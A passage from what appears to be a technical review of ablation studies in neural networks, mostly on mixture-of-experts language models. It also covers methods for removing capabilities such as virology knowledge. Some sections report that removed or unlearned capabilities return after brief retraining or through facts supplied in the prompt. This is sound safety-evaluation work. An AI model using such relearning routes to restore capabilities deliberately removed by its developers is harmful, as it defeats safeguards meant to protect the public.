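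Retraining the surroundings can also change how much the experts' learned content seems to matter. Roy and colleagues added a new task, the flow in a heat exchanger, by training a private interface and gate around a frozen library. With the full training data, the error was 0.719% with the trained library and 0.790% with a library of random weights. With 1% of the data, the gap was wider, at 5.88% against 7.50%. This experiment doesn't measure the same thing as the forced routes, because the task was different and the surroundings could adapt to the random weights. But the results suggest that randomising weights at inference may make performance collapse even where the learned content helps little.

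On a second new task, predicting the coolant flow between the fuel rods of a nuclear reactor, the model with the random library had an error of 4.52% in the main run, against 0.121% for the model with the trained library. Most of that 37-fold difference arose because the model with the random library misjudged the overall temperature by 26 degrees, while the model with the trained library was off by half a degree. With the average level of each field subtracted, the two models' errors in its spatial pattern differed by a factor of 2.1 at most. The model with the trained library learned the temperature level in all three runs, and the model with the random library learned it in one. It would therefore be misleading to say that the random library left the model unable to predict the coolant flow.

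### Double dissociations without modules

In a double dissociation, each skill survives the removal that damages the other, so neither general disruption nor the fragility of one skill can explain the results. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, produced a double dissociation in a network that had no module for either skill, although neuropsychologists had long treated the pattern as strong evidence for separate mental modules.

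The network, which Plaut had developed with Tim Shallice in 1993, pronounces written words through their meaning. Some patients with brain damage read concrete words such as "chair" much better than abstract words such as "truth", and a few show the opposite. Damaging the network reproduced both patterns, although it processes all words with the same units and connections. *Commentary on Thomas*, a later discussion of the result, explains how. Feed-forward connections lead from a word's spelling to its meaning, and recurrent connections let the active features of the meaning support one another until the pattern is complete. Concrete words have more features in this network, so they get more help from the recurrent connections and depend less on the feed-forward ones. Damage to the feed-forward connections therefore harms abstract words more, and damage to the recurrent connections harms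 concrete words more.

A researcher who knew only the scores might call one set of connections "the abstract-word module" and the other "the concrete-word module". Both names would pass a test of selectivity, but they would be wrong because every word uses both sets.

One could fairly object that the network does have modules, because the two sets of connections are separate parts with different functions. That makes the example more relevant to labelled modules, since damaging the connections correctly distinguished two parts that do different things, and only the names were wrong. Plaut doesn't deny that the network is specialised, but argues that its specialisation doesn't correspond transparently to its structure. According to *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks*, the traditional reasoning pictures the mind as a set of discrete components, each with its own function,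 and assumes that damage sometimes affects one component and leaves the rest alone. With an artificial network, a researcher can guarantee the second assumption by choosing what to remove, but can't take for granted that each component has one nameable function, because that is what the test was supposed to find out.

Researchers can guard against this mistake by matching the test items on the property behind the rival explanation. If the abstract and concrete words had the same number of features, the dissociation in Plaut's network should shrink or disappear, and so would the support for the names. For a "logic" and a "social" module, a researcher might match the questions for length and answer format. No list of such properties is complete, but the obvious ones are easy to check.

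Chance can also produce misleading dissociations. Plaut compared many lesions of the same size and found that their effects varied. Random damage to either set of connections could sometimes produce either deficit, so a single patient or a single ablation may be a poor guide to the function of the damaged part. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single route and a single mechanism that still shows apparent double dissociations, and argues that these are merely the two tails of a bell curve.

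Suppose that ablating any one of 128 experts affects logic and social reasoning equally on average, but that the difference between the two losses varies by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. Ablating about three of the experts will then seem to harm logic by at least 20 points more than social reasoning, and ablating about three others will seem to do the reverse. Picking one expert from each group gives an apparent double dissociation that is due to chance. Salomone and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the names of their expert groups before ablating anything. Researchers who find their experts by searching through ablations need to repeat the result on new questions. Ideally, they would also report the differences for all the experts, so that readers can judge whether the chosen ones are unusual.

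The psychologist Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation can't serve as a general principle for discovering how a mind is organised, and that each result has to be weighed with the other evidence. A simpler pattern, the single dissociation, is sometimes more informative. In phonological dyslexia, for example, patients can still read most familiar words but have trouble with invented ones. This is a problem for some network models of reading, because those models make definite predictions about what damage should do.

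## Does an unchanged score show that the module lacks the skill?

An unchanged score after an ablation is weak evidence that the module lacks the skill, because another module may have the same skill, as with the duplicate arithmetic experts in the earlier example.

### Two modules that can each do the job

The table shows three invented systems, each with two modules, A and B. All three score 80% with both modules and 40% with neither.

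| System | Score with only A | Score with only B | Loss from removing one | Loss from removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either module is enough | 80 | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| Each module adds half | 60 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Both modules are needed | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

To detect redundancy, a researcher has to compare the joint loss with the sum of the single losses. In the top system, the joint loss is 40 points, while the single losses sum to zero. In the middle system, the two are equal, so the modules contribute independently. In the bottom system, the single losses add up to 80, twice the joint loss, because each module is useless without the other.

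The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, gives each module a share of the credit. Start with no modules, add them one at a time, and note how much the score rises when a given module joins. The module's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ modules and $v(S)$ is the score with only the modules in $S$, the value for module $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

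With two modules there are only two orders. In the top system, A adds 40 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its value is $(40 + 0)/2 = 20$, and so is B's. The values always add up to the full gain of 40 points, so they can't both be zero, as the score drops from single ablations are.

But the Shapley value shows only that a module contributes, not whether another could replace it. In the bottom system, A adds nothing if it comes first and 40 points if it comes second, which again averages 20. The modules in the middle system also get 20. A researcher therefore needs the single ablations as well.

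More copies make the problem worse. If eight modules can each perform the whole task, each gets a Shapley value of 5 points, and removing any seven has no effect. Checking every combination is impossible in a large model, since the 128 experts in one layer of Command A+ have about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ subsets. Researchers would have to sample random orders or test the combinations they most suspect.

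Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the difficulty to the theory of causation behind ablation, in which one event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. In a standard counterexample, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The bottle would still have broken if either rock were taken away, so by this test neither rock mattered. Similarly, if two neurons in a network can each push a third close to its maximum output, removing one of them hardly changes the third's output.

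Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if she had missed. Mueller writes that ablation would find the first cause but not its backup until someone removed the first. That holds only if the backup is imperfect. With a perfect backup, removing either component alone leaves the score unchanged, so ablation finds neither. One remedy is to ablate sets of components. Another is to activate a component on inputs where it is normally inactive and check whether the behaviour appears.

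Language models do have backups, but Mueller concedes that nobody had yet shown simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. Mueller also concedes that several causes of one effect usually add up, so each has some measurable influence. Real modules may therefore lie between the top and middle rows of the table.

### Later layers that make up for a loss

In 2022, researchers studying GPT-2 Small found "backup heads", attention heads that took over when others were ablated. They suspected dropout was the cause, because it switches off random units during training and so favours networks with redundant parts. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout is not required for this behaviour.

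The researchers measured each layer's importance in two ways, on 1,209 prompts that asked for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the score of the model's top-scoring answer, with everything else held fixed. Its total effect is how far that score falls when the layer's output is replaced with one from another prompt and the later layers are allowed to change in response. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it ought to be at least as large, since an ablation can also disrupt the later layers.

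Part of the explanation is that another attention layer contributed more to the answer. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 greatly increased the contribution of the attention in layer 20. The late feed-forward layers also compensated. They normally lower the score of the preferred answer, and they lowered it less when the ablated layer was no longer raising it. In the middle of the network, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score, so removing a layer that directly contributes 10 units lowers the final score by only about 3.

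When layer 20 takes over, the network evidently has a second way to produce the answer, but when a later layer suppresses the answer less, no other part needs to hold the same function. The balance shifted towards reduced suppression with depth, and after ablations at layer 23 of 32, nearly all the compensation came from the feed-forward layers. A small loss is therefore weak evidence that the function exists in two places, and also weak evidence that the ablated part lacked it.

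A recent follow-up suggests that layers also counteract one another in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven families of language models. In five of them, a layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The pattern developed during pretraining and was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers.

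They then scaled one layer's contribution to the next layer's input from zero to double its usual size. The larger the contribution, the more strongly the next layer's output opposed it. When the contribution was removed entirely, the next layer's output pointed in the same direction as the missing contribution, especially in early layers, and so partly replaced it. They warn that complete removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that this compensation may come from a separate mechanism from the opposition. It probably does at least in GPT-2, which has backup heads but didn't show the opposition between neighbouring layers.

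If the next layer cancels part of what a module writes, ablating the module measures only the effect of the part that isn't cancelled. A module could therefore write a lot about a subject on every token and still appear to do nothing, even if no other module duplicates its work. Patrawala and colleagues did not test MoE models, and McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, so neither result shows how much self-repair to expect after removing a single expert.

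### Removing most of the experts in one layer

Engmann and colleagues have studied harmless ablations in MoE models most closely. They tested whether four statistics that engineers use to decide which experts to delete can predict which deletions will hurt the model. The statistics were how often the router selects an expert, how large the expert's output is, how much that output varies, and the average gate weight the expert gets when it runs. The three models were OLMoE (64 experts per layer, 8 active), Qwen1.5-MoE (60 plus a shared expert, 4 active) and DeepSeek-V2-Lite (64 plus two shared, 6 active).

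For each statistic, they tested 200 token positions in each of five layers per model. At each position, they ranked the active experts by the statistic, then ablated the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked experts separately and recorded the rise in loss each time. If the statistic predicts the effect of ablation well, removing the highest-ranked expert should usually raise the loss more. They summarised the difference as Cohen's $d$, the average difference divided by its standard deviation across positions.

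None of the 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model met the criterion, which required significance on both a t-test and a Wilcoxon test after correcting for the number of comparisons. The largest effect was 0.222, for the variability of an expert's output in Qwen's last layer. It passed the t-test but failed the Wilcoxon test, which depends less on a few extreme values. Several effects were negative, meaning that removing the lowest-ranked expert hurt slightly more.

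As a control, Engmann and colleagues ranked the experts by the gate weight that the router gave them at that token. This ranking predicted the damage in OLMoE's last layer, with $d = 0.231$ and a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.37, but didn't clearly do so in any layer of the other two models. They take the OLMoE result as proof that their test was sensitive enough to find a real effect.

The control fails by the paper's own rule. Its p-value was 0.0013 on the t-test but 0.019 on the Wilcoxon test, which misses the corrected threshold of 0.01, and the paper rejected the similar result in Qwen on the same check. The sample is also small: with 200 positions and a threshold of 0.0025, a t-test would detect a true effect of 0.2 only about 40% of the time. The paper acknowledges that the intervals are wide, and claims only that no statistic was reliably useful, not that the true effects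 are zero. It is fair to conclude that none of these statistics is a strong guide to which expert matters at a given token.

A second experiment tested redundancy more directly. At 500 token positions, they removed the active experts of one OLMoE layer in descending order of gate weight. The table gives the average rise in loss, in nats, for four of the six layers they tested.

| Experts removed (of 8 active) | Layer 0 | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
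|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.060 | 0.155 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.073 | 0.290 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

In the five layers tested between layers 0 and 9, deleting seven of the eight experts raised the loss by at most 0.083 nats, or about 9% in perplexity. In layer 15, the last layer, it raised the loss by 0.431 nats, or about 54% in perplexity. Engmann and colleagues conclude that the early layers are so redundant that almost any rule for choosing which experts to delete will look harmless there.

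Redundancy among the experts is only one possible reason. Early experts also change the residual stream much less. Removing one expert shifted the layer's output by 0.0041 on average in layer 0 and by 0.1697 in layer 15, about 41 times as much. The early experts may do little that needs replacing, although in Qwen the shift grew similarly with depth and importance was not similarly concentrated in the final layers. Self-repair could also contribute, since fifteen later layers can compensate for an ablation in layer 0 and none can for one in layer 15. To separate these explanations, one could ablate an early layer's experts while holding the later layers' outputs at their normal values, as McGrath and colleagues did to measure direct effects.

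Averages also hide the tokens that depend on the missing experts. With seven experts removed, the median rise in loss stayed below 0.02 nats in every tested layer, including layer 15. But in layer 15, the loss rose by at least 2.6 nats at the worst-affected 5% of positions, so the model gave the correct token less than a thirteenth of its former probability. The corresponding figure for the earlier layers was 0.7 nats or less. An expert that matters only for rare tokens could therefore look dispensable on ordinary text. All the text in this study came from Wikipedia, and the researchers did not sort it by skill, so the results provide little evidence about whether any particular label is right.

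### When harmless removals add up

Removing experts from one layer leaves all the other layers intact. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, restricted how many experts OLMoE could use, apparently in every layer at once. They gave it prompts such as "The capital of Canada is the city of" and counted how often the right answer was among its ten most probable tokens. This happened on 15–19% of prompts with one expert active, 81% with three and 83% with four. Engmann and colleagues could reduce the same model to one expert in an early layer with almost no loss in performance, but it failed on most of these prompts when the restriction apparently applied to every layer.

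Qwen1.5-MoE scored 82% with the shared expert and only the highest-ranked routed expert, compared with 85% with all four routed experts. It scored 4% with the shared expert and only the second-ranked routed expert. The lower-ranked experts therefore add little when the top one is present, but they can't replace it.

Li and colleagues also blocked the experts that the router selected most often for each type of fact. They scored the models by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which gives 1 when the right answer is the model's first choice, ½ when it is second, ⅓ when it is third, and so on.

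| Type of fact | Qwen: none, 5 and 10 experts blocked | OLMoE: none, 5 and 10 experts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 0.71, 0.68, 0.40 | 1.00, 0.76, 0.76 |
| Language of a country | 0.94, 0.92, 0.92 | 0.96, 0.87, 0.68 |
| Person's birthplace | 0.85, 0.83, 0.81 | 0.82, 0.80, 0.60 |
| Colour of a fruit's inside | 0.74, 0.63, 0.60 | 0.76, 0.52, 0.41 |
| Category of an object | 0.83, 0.80, 0.79 | 0.80, 0.70, 0.66 |

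Blocking five experts in Qwen lowers the score on capitals by 0.03, while blocking ten lowers it by 0.31. A study that stopped at five would have found almost no effect. Li and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the loss of core experts, such as expert 48 in layer 21, but that expert was already among the first five. Either the essential experts are among the next five, or each group can compensate for the loss of the other. Blocking only the sixth to tenth experts would show which explanation is right. A large drop would mean that those experts are essential, and a small one would mean that the two groups are redundant.

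In the same model, blocking expert 59 in layer 20, the expert selected most often for capitals, lowered the MRR only from 0.71 to 0.68. In a separate test, Li and colleagues used the reverse intervention that Mueller recommends. They suppressed an attention head that influences which experts run, which lowered the MRR by 29%, and then forced expert 59 to run anyway, which brought the MRR back to 85% of its original value. The expert can evidently help with the task even though blocking it alone barely lowers the score, but Li and colleagues do not report whether forcing a random expert to run would have helped as much.

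They conclude that deeper models are more robust because Qwen, with 24 layers, lost less than OLMoE, with 16. In the table, Qwen lost less on four of the five types of fact, but on capitals it lost more, about 44% of its score against OLMoE's 24%. (The paper's abstract gives OLMoE's loss as 76%, apparently by mistaking the remaining 0.76 for the drop.) The comparison also can't separate the effect of depth from that of Qwen's shared expert, which stayed on during every ablation and which OLMoE lacks.

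### Whether a removed skill comes back

Redundancy becomes a practical problem when someone removes modules to take away a capability, as Wang and colleagues proposed doing with groups of EMO's experts.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of a skill that survives the removal of the module named for it. A small model was trained on children's stories, with one expert for stories that mention forests or trees and another for the rest. Removing the forest expert made the model worse at forest stories when all of them had been labelled, but better when some labels were missing. In the second case, the other expert had learned from the unlabelled forest stories and a much larger body of other text, so it had become better at forest stories than the forest expert.

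In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Gradient routing blocks or reduces some of those changes so that examples of an unwanted subject mainly alter a chosen part of the network, which researchers later delete. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) works through a simplified case in which some hidden units learn only from one repeated text and the others learn only from everything else. The second group can still learn from other examples what the repeated text teaches, so researchers need to test what is left after the deletion.

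Researchers can test whether a network still contains a removed skill by retraining it briefly on the removed subject. If the skill returns much faster than a network lacking it could learn it, the content was probably still there. Cloud and colleagues applied this test to a model with 0.7 billion parameters, in which they had directed the learning from 20 words related to virology to a small set of neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 nats on virology text and 1.94 on general text, so the damage at first looked general. They then trained the model for 32 steps on general text and for 20 steps on two virology examples. The loss remained 0.18 nats above its original level on virology text and 0.03 above it on general text. Retraining had therefore repaired most of the damage, and what remained was mainly on virology.

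In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version and measured relearning against better baselines. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology updated only the reserved weights. On some of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the model learned to work without them. After training, they set those weights to zero.

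They compared this with two kinds of filtering, which keep the unwanted articles out of the training data. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. A fourth model was trained on all the articles and then went through RMU, which corrupts a finished model's internal representation of a subject. The table shows how much retraining each model needed to match an ordinary model's biology loss.

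| Method | Retraining steps | Biology text used (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Reserved weights set to zero | 350 | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |

The RMU model evidently still contained much of its biology, since it needed only about a seventh as much text as the models that had never seen the articles. Deleting the reserved weights left a model that had about as much to learn as the filtered ones. Recovery is still feasible for anyone with the data and a small model, since 92 million tokens is roughly two thirds of the biology in the original training text (about 137 million tokens). The method also reduced general performance by as much as a 5–6% cut in training compute would. This slightly weaker model might be slower to relearn anything, and in the later stages of retraining it did no better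 than a weakly filtered model that the researchers had stopped early to match its general loss.

Shilov and colleagues also measured how much of a subject leaks into the rest of the network when labels are missing. In a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes those weights too, an effect Cloud and colleagues had called absorption. Absorption reduces redundancy because it leaves less error for the rest of the network to correct, so training does less to teach it the same thing.

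### Removable modules in larger models

The most recent of these methods uses modules in the structural sense. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added four small feed-forward networks to each layer, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Labels on the training data determine which module runs, so there is no router to learn. On virology text, the main network and the virology module both run. The module always learns from the text, while the main network learns from it only a random fraction of the time (half in the main experiments). A higher fraction makes the model better at virology but the module less separate, so the fraction controls how redundant the module and the main network are.

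Each model's score is its compute ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the model predicts a kind of text as well as an ordinary model trained on everything, and a ratio of 0.5 means that it predicts that text as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training. In a trial on children's stories with four removable topics, topics were removed and the model was then retrained for 75 steps on 128 stories from each.

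| Method | Ratio after removal | Ratio after brief retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Removable modules | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Never trained on the topic | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters, taken off | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning after training (MaxEnt) | 0.84 | 0.98 |

With its module for alien-encounter stories removed, the model reached a ratio of 0.77 on those stories, close to the 0.78 of a model that had never seen any. Both ratios are high because most of what it takes to predict these stories can be learned from any children's story. The module may therefore hold everything that is special about them, even though removing it causes only a modest loss. The fair comparison is with a model that never learned the topic, rather than with a score near zero. On the same comparison, unlearning after training left most of the topic in place, since 75 steps brought it back almost completely.

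The adapters' ratios are lower partly because their base model was weaker, reaching only 0.84 on ordinary stories compared with 0.94 for the model with removable modules. In an 800-million-parameter model trained on the four real subjects, adapters and removable modules did about equally well at keeping and removing capabilities. But when half the training data had no labels, the ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with removable modules and 0.85 with either adapters or filtering, both of which train the main network on unlabelled virology as if it were ordinary text.

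Roland and colleagues trained models with up to five billion parameters. As the models grew, removal took away a larger share of the targeted capability, and retraining restored less of it. However, they used the same 0.5 million tokens to retrain models of every size, and this was a smaller share of the original training data for larger models. An attacker with more text or compute would recover more of the capability, as they would with a filtered model. The researchers measured only how well the models predict text, and they don't know whether later training to follow instructions would keep the capabilities separate.

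Some lost abilities can be recovered without retraining. Shilov and colleagues expect that a user could supply the missing facts in the prompt, as other researchers have done with filtered models. A model that has lost its knowledge of biology may still be able to reason about a biology text in its prompt.

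## Does the verdict depend on the label, the data and the metric?

Even with a good random control, an ablation can support a label on one body of text but not on another. The clearest evidence comes from the test of Command A+, because Salomone and colleagues scored the same removals in several ways. Three of their six labelled groups of experts count as modules under the rule they registered in advance, but only one does under a stricter version.

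### Six families and a one-third rule

Each group, or family, consists of the 16 experts with the highest lift for one label. A family counts as a module if masking it damages its own skill by more than the band set by masking random groups of 16 experts, and damages any other skill at most a third as much. The researchers compared languages only with other languages, and mathematics, code and general tasks only with one another. The table shows increases in negative log-likelihood (NLL), in nats.

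| Family | Own skill | Top of the random band | Worst effect on another skill | A third of the effect on its own skill | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | 0.60 | Passes |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 0.43 | Passes by 0.002 |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | 0.21 | Fails |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | 0.12 | Passes |
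| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | 0.16 | Fails by 0.009 |
| General | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | – | Fails the random control |

Removing the Arabic family raises the loss on Arabic text by 1.80 nats, which takes perplexity from 8.2 to 49. The worst effect elsewhere is 0.43 nats, well below a third of 1.80 (0.60), so Arabic passes easily. Removing the Spanish family raises the loss on Spanish text by 1.29 nats. A third of that and the worst effect elsewhere both round to 0.43, and Spanish passes by only 0.002 nats. Code misses by 0.009. The rule therefore counts Spanish as a module and code as a failure, although their margins differ by only about a hundredth of a nat.

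The researchers set the limit at a ratio of one third before seeing the results, so they can't have chosen it to fit them, but it is still a convention. With a limit of one half, code would also pass, bringing the total to four modules. With one quarter, only Arabic and mathematics would pass, and with one fifth, no module would.

### What the stricter rule adds

The stricter rule accounts for uncertainty. Salomone and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals by bootstrapping, repeatedly resampling the tested texts with replacement and recalculating the damage. The lower bound for damage to a family's own skill must exceed the random band, and the upper bound for the worst damage elsewhere must be less than a third of that lower bound.

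The interval for Arabic runs from 1.73 to 1.86, so the limit drops only from 0.60 to 0.58, and Arabic passes again. For Spanish, the low estimate is 1.23, which gives a limit of 0.41. The measured effect on Arabic text, 0.43, is above that limit, so Spanish fails however precisely the researchers measured that effect.

Mathematics fails for a different reason. Its low estimate is 0.33, which gives a limit of 0.11, and the measured effect on general tasks is only 0.08, so the failure must come from the uncertainty in that 0.08. Removing the mathematics family does slightly less damage elsewhere, as a share of the damage to its own skill, than removing the Arabic one (about 22% compared with 24%). The effects are small and the measurements noisy, so the label "mathematics" is more accurately called unproven than wrong.

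The stricter rule also differs from the one the researchers had registered, which used the measured effects without intervals. Their headline result of one module in six is a reasonable reading of the data, but the registered rule gives three in six.

Neither rule accounts for the damage that removing any set of experts does to other skills. Removing the Spanish family raised the loss on Arabic text by 0.43 nats, but removing a random set of 16 experts can raise it by up to about 0.64. Spanish may therefore fail the stricter rule because Arabic is easily damaged in this model, not because the Spanish experts have a specific role in Arabic.

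By the standard of a double dissociation, the Arabic and Spanish families are clearly distinct. Removing the Arabic family raises loss by 1.80 nats on Arabic and at most 0.43 on Spanish, while removing the Spanish family raises it by 1.29 on Spanish and 0.43 on Arabic. Mathematics and code show the same pattern with smaller effects. The results are good evidence against the idea that most of these families serve only one skill, but they are compatible with a good deal of specialisation.

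### Spanish on two corpora

Salomone and colleagues tested the languages on FLoRes-200, which contains the same passages translated into many languages, and on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The Spanish family was selective on FLoRes-200. Its effect of 0.43 on Arabic, which makes it borderline, was measured on the Wikipedia articles.

They suggest that Spanish fails because it shares experts with Arabic, but say they haven't isolated the cause. The two families share two of their 16 experts, the same number that two random sets of 16 drawn from 128 would share on average. The difference between the collections may matter more, because the FLoRes-200 passages have the same content in every language, whereas Wikipedia articles in Spanish and Arabic can differ in subject as well as language.

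The two shared experts are numbers 30 and 86, and the researchers give no layer for them, so each family appears to be a list of 16 expert numbers that were masked in every layer. Expert 30 in one layer is a separate network from expert 30 in the next, and because the numbering is arbitrary, the two may do unrelated things. A family chosen this way could contain excellent Arabic experts in some layers and irrelevant ones in others, which would make it look less selective than a family chosen layer by layer.

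Some evidence suggests that the layer matters. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, picked experts separately in each layer and raised their router scores, which makes them more likely to run. Favouring 22 experts associated with English mathematics in the middle layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B raised its average score on mathematics problems in ten other languages from 76.4% to 78.0%. Extending the intervention even slightly beyond those layers made the model worse. The gain is small, and the researchers tuned the settings for each model, but the contrast between layers held in all three models they tried.

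### Mathematics and code under different metrics

Salomone and colleagues used three metrics for mathematics and code: how many questions the model answered correctly, how well it predicted the text of the question, and how well it predicted the correct solution. The figures for these skills in the table above appear to use the third metric.

| Family | Metric | Damage to its own skill | Worst damage to another skill | Ratio |
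|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Correct answers | 16 points | 11 points | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | NLL of the solution | 0.37 nats | 0.08 nats | 0.22 |
| Code | Correct answers | 0 points | – | – |
| Code | NLL of the question | 1.29 nats | 0.62 nats | 0.48 |
| Code | NLL of the solution | 0.49 nats | 0.17 nats | 0.35 |

When the metric is correct answers, removing the mathematics family does more than two thirds as much damage to MMLU-Pro as to MATH, so the family is far from selective. It easily passes as selective if the metric is the likelihood of the solution. The researchers' explanation is that answering a question requires reasoning, which the same experts may help with in any subject. Predicting a short solution that is already written down requires much less reasoning.

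The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The fall of 0.16 on MATH is four questions out of 25. Even if the ablation made four right answers wrong and no wrong answers right, a split that one-sided would occur by chance one time in eight. The fall on MMLU-Pro is about nine questions out of 80, so the evidence is stronger for off-target damage than for on-target damage. If the model had lost nine of the 25 MATH questions, the family would have passed the one-third rule on this metric too.

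The zero for code comes from 60 programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark. If the family were essential for 3% of such problems, a sample of 60 would contain none of them about one time in six. Both likelihood metrics, however, indicate that these experts process code but are not selective for it.

Only the Arabic family held up on every measurement that could test it. Those measurements didn't include correct answers, because the reading-comprehension scores for languages were too close to the maximum to be useful. A score near the maximum can still fall a long way, though, so if removing the Arabic family left reading comprehension intact, the family may matter more for producing Arabic than for understanding it.

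Accuracy can even rise for reasons unrelated to the skill. When Zhou and colleagues removed the top 10% of neurons for medical multiple-choice questions from Qwen1.5-MoE, its score on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions answered yes, no or maybe, rose from 14.6% to 46.4%. The intact model had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions. After the ablation it answered mostly yes or no, which is correct more often, but answering yes every time would have scored 55.2%. The scores alone might lead someone to conclude that the medical neurons were preventing the model from using its medical knowledge.

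### How far the controls go

Salomone and colleagues ran their procedure on Qwen3-30B-A3B as a positive control, because Bandarkar and colleagues had found separate experts for languages and tasks in that model. In the earlier study, an expert counted as multilingual if its share of the tokens in a language other than English was at least 30 percentage points higher than its share of the tokens in general English text. The criterion for mathematics and medicine was similar. No expert in any of the four models met both criteria, but an expert with a 29-point preference for each would have counted as neither.

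The control recovered this structure. The sets of top experts for two languages overlapped by 0.60 on average, where 1 means identical sets, while the sets for a language and a task overlapped by 0.19. In Command A+, the overlaps were 0.49 and 0.40, so its routing separates languages from capabilities much less clearly. The comparison is approximate because the models differ in depth and the researchers used different texts and contrasts.

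These overlaps come from routing, so the control shows that the method can find separate groups of experts where they exist. The researchers report no ablation of Qwen3, which would have shown whether real modules pass the one-third rule. MiCRo would be a natural choice for that test because its designers trained its modules to match their names. The researchers acknowledge that the study also has no negative control. They could, for example, build families from an arbitrary label, such as whether a text's title has an even number of letters, and count how many pass.

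The main run used a version of Command A+ with expert weights compressed to four bits, which might have blurred the differences between experts. A run at full precision ruled out that explanation, because Arabic was again the only family to pass the stricter rule, with an effect of 1.81 nats. Spanish passed the registered rule by 0.002 in the main run but failed it by 0.015 at full precision, so storing the same weights more precisely was enough to reverse its verdict.

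The researchers also masked up to 32 of the routed experts that all kinds of text use most, leaving the always-on expert in place. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell gradually, by only about 0.11 in total, about as much as it fell after they removed the 16 mathematics experts. Redundancy may explain why masking these experts had so little effect, but how often they were used was still a poor guide to their importance.

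### Labels that are too broad

"Code" and "mathematics" may be the wrong kind of name for an expert. *The Expert Strikes Back* argues that experts specialise in tasks much narrower than a subject. One expert in the last layer of OLMoE is active inside LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulas, and makes closing brackets more likely. Calling it the LaTeX expert would be misleading, because it does only one job within LaTeX. Other experts complete patent boilerplate or chemical names that end in "-amine".

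A broad label can fail a selectivity test even when a narrower one is exactly right. Suppose removing an expert raises the loss by 0.6 nats on closing brackets and changes nothing else, and that closing brackets make up 10% of the tokens in code and 5% in mathematical text. The average loss then rises by 0.06 nats on code and 0.03 on mathematics. The label "code" fails the one-third rule because the off-target effect is half the on-target effect, but "closing brackets" would pass because it has no off-target effect. Something similar could explain why removing the code family from Command A+ harms mathematics, but testing that would require text sorted into much finer categories.

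The Hamburg researchers give three kinds of evidence. For the first, they grouped OLMoE's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters of related words and measured how far each expert's preferences differed from its layer's average. In the late layers, experts looked much more specialised with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Part of this increase is automatic, because merging clusters can hide differences but can't create them. An expert that promotes twice the usual share of words about bees and no words about honey may look exactly average in a cluster that covers both. But an expert in a broad subject would also stand out with 10 clusters, and these experts stood out much less.

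They also had a language model name each expert after reading the 20 passages where the expert's output was largest. A second model then used the name to tell passages that activated the expert from passages that didn't. Most names had an F1 score above 0.8, and the hit rate was high in all three models they labelled.

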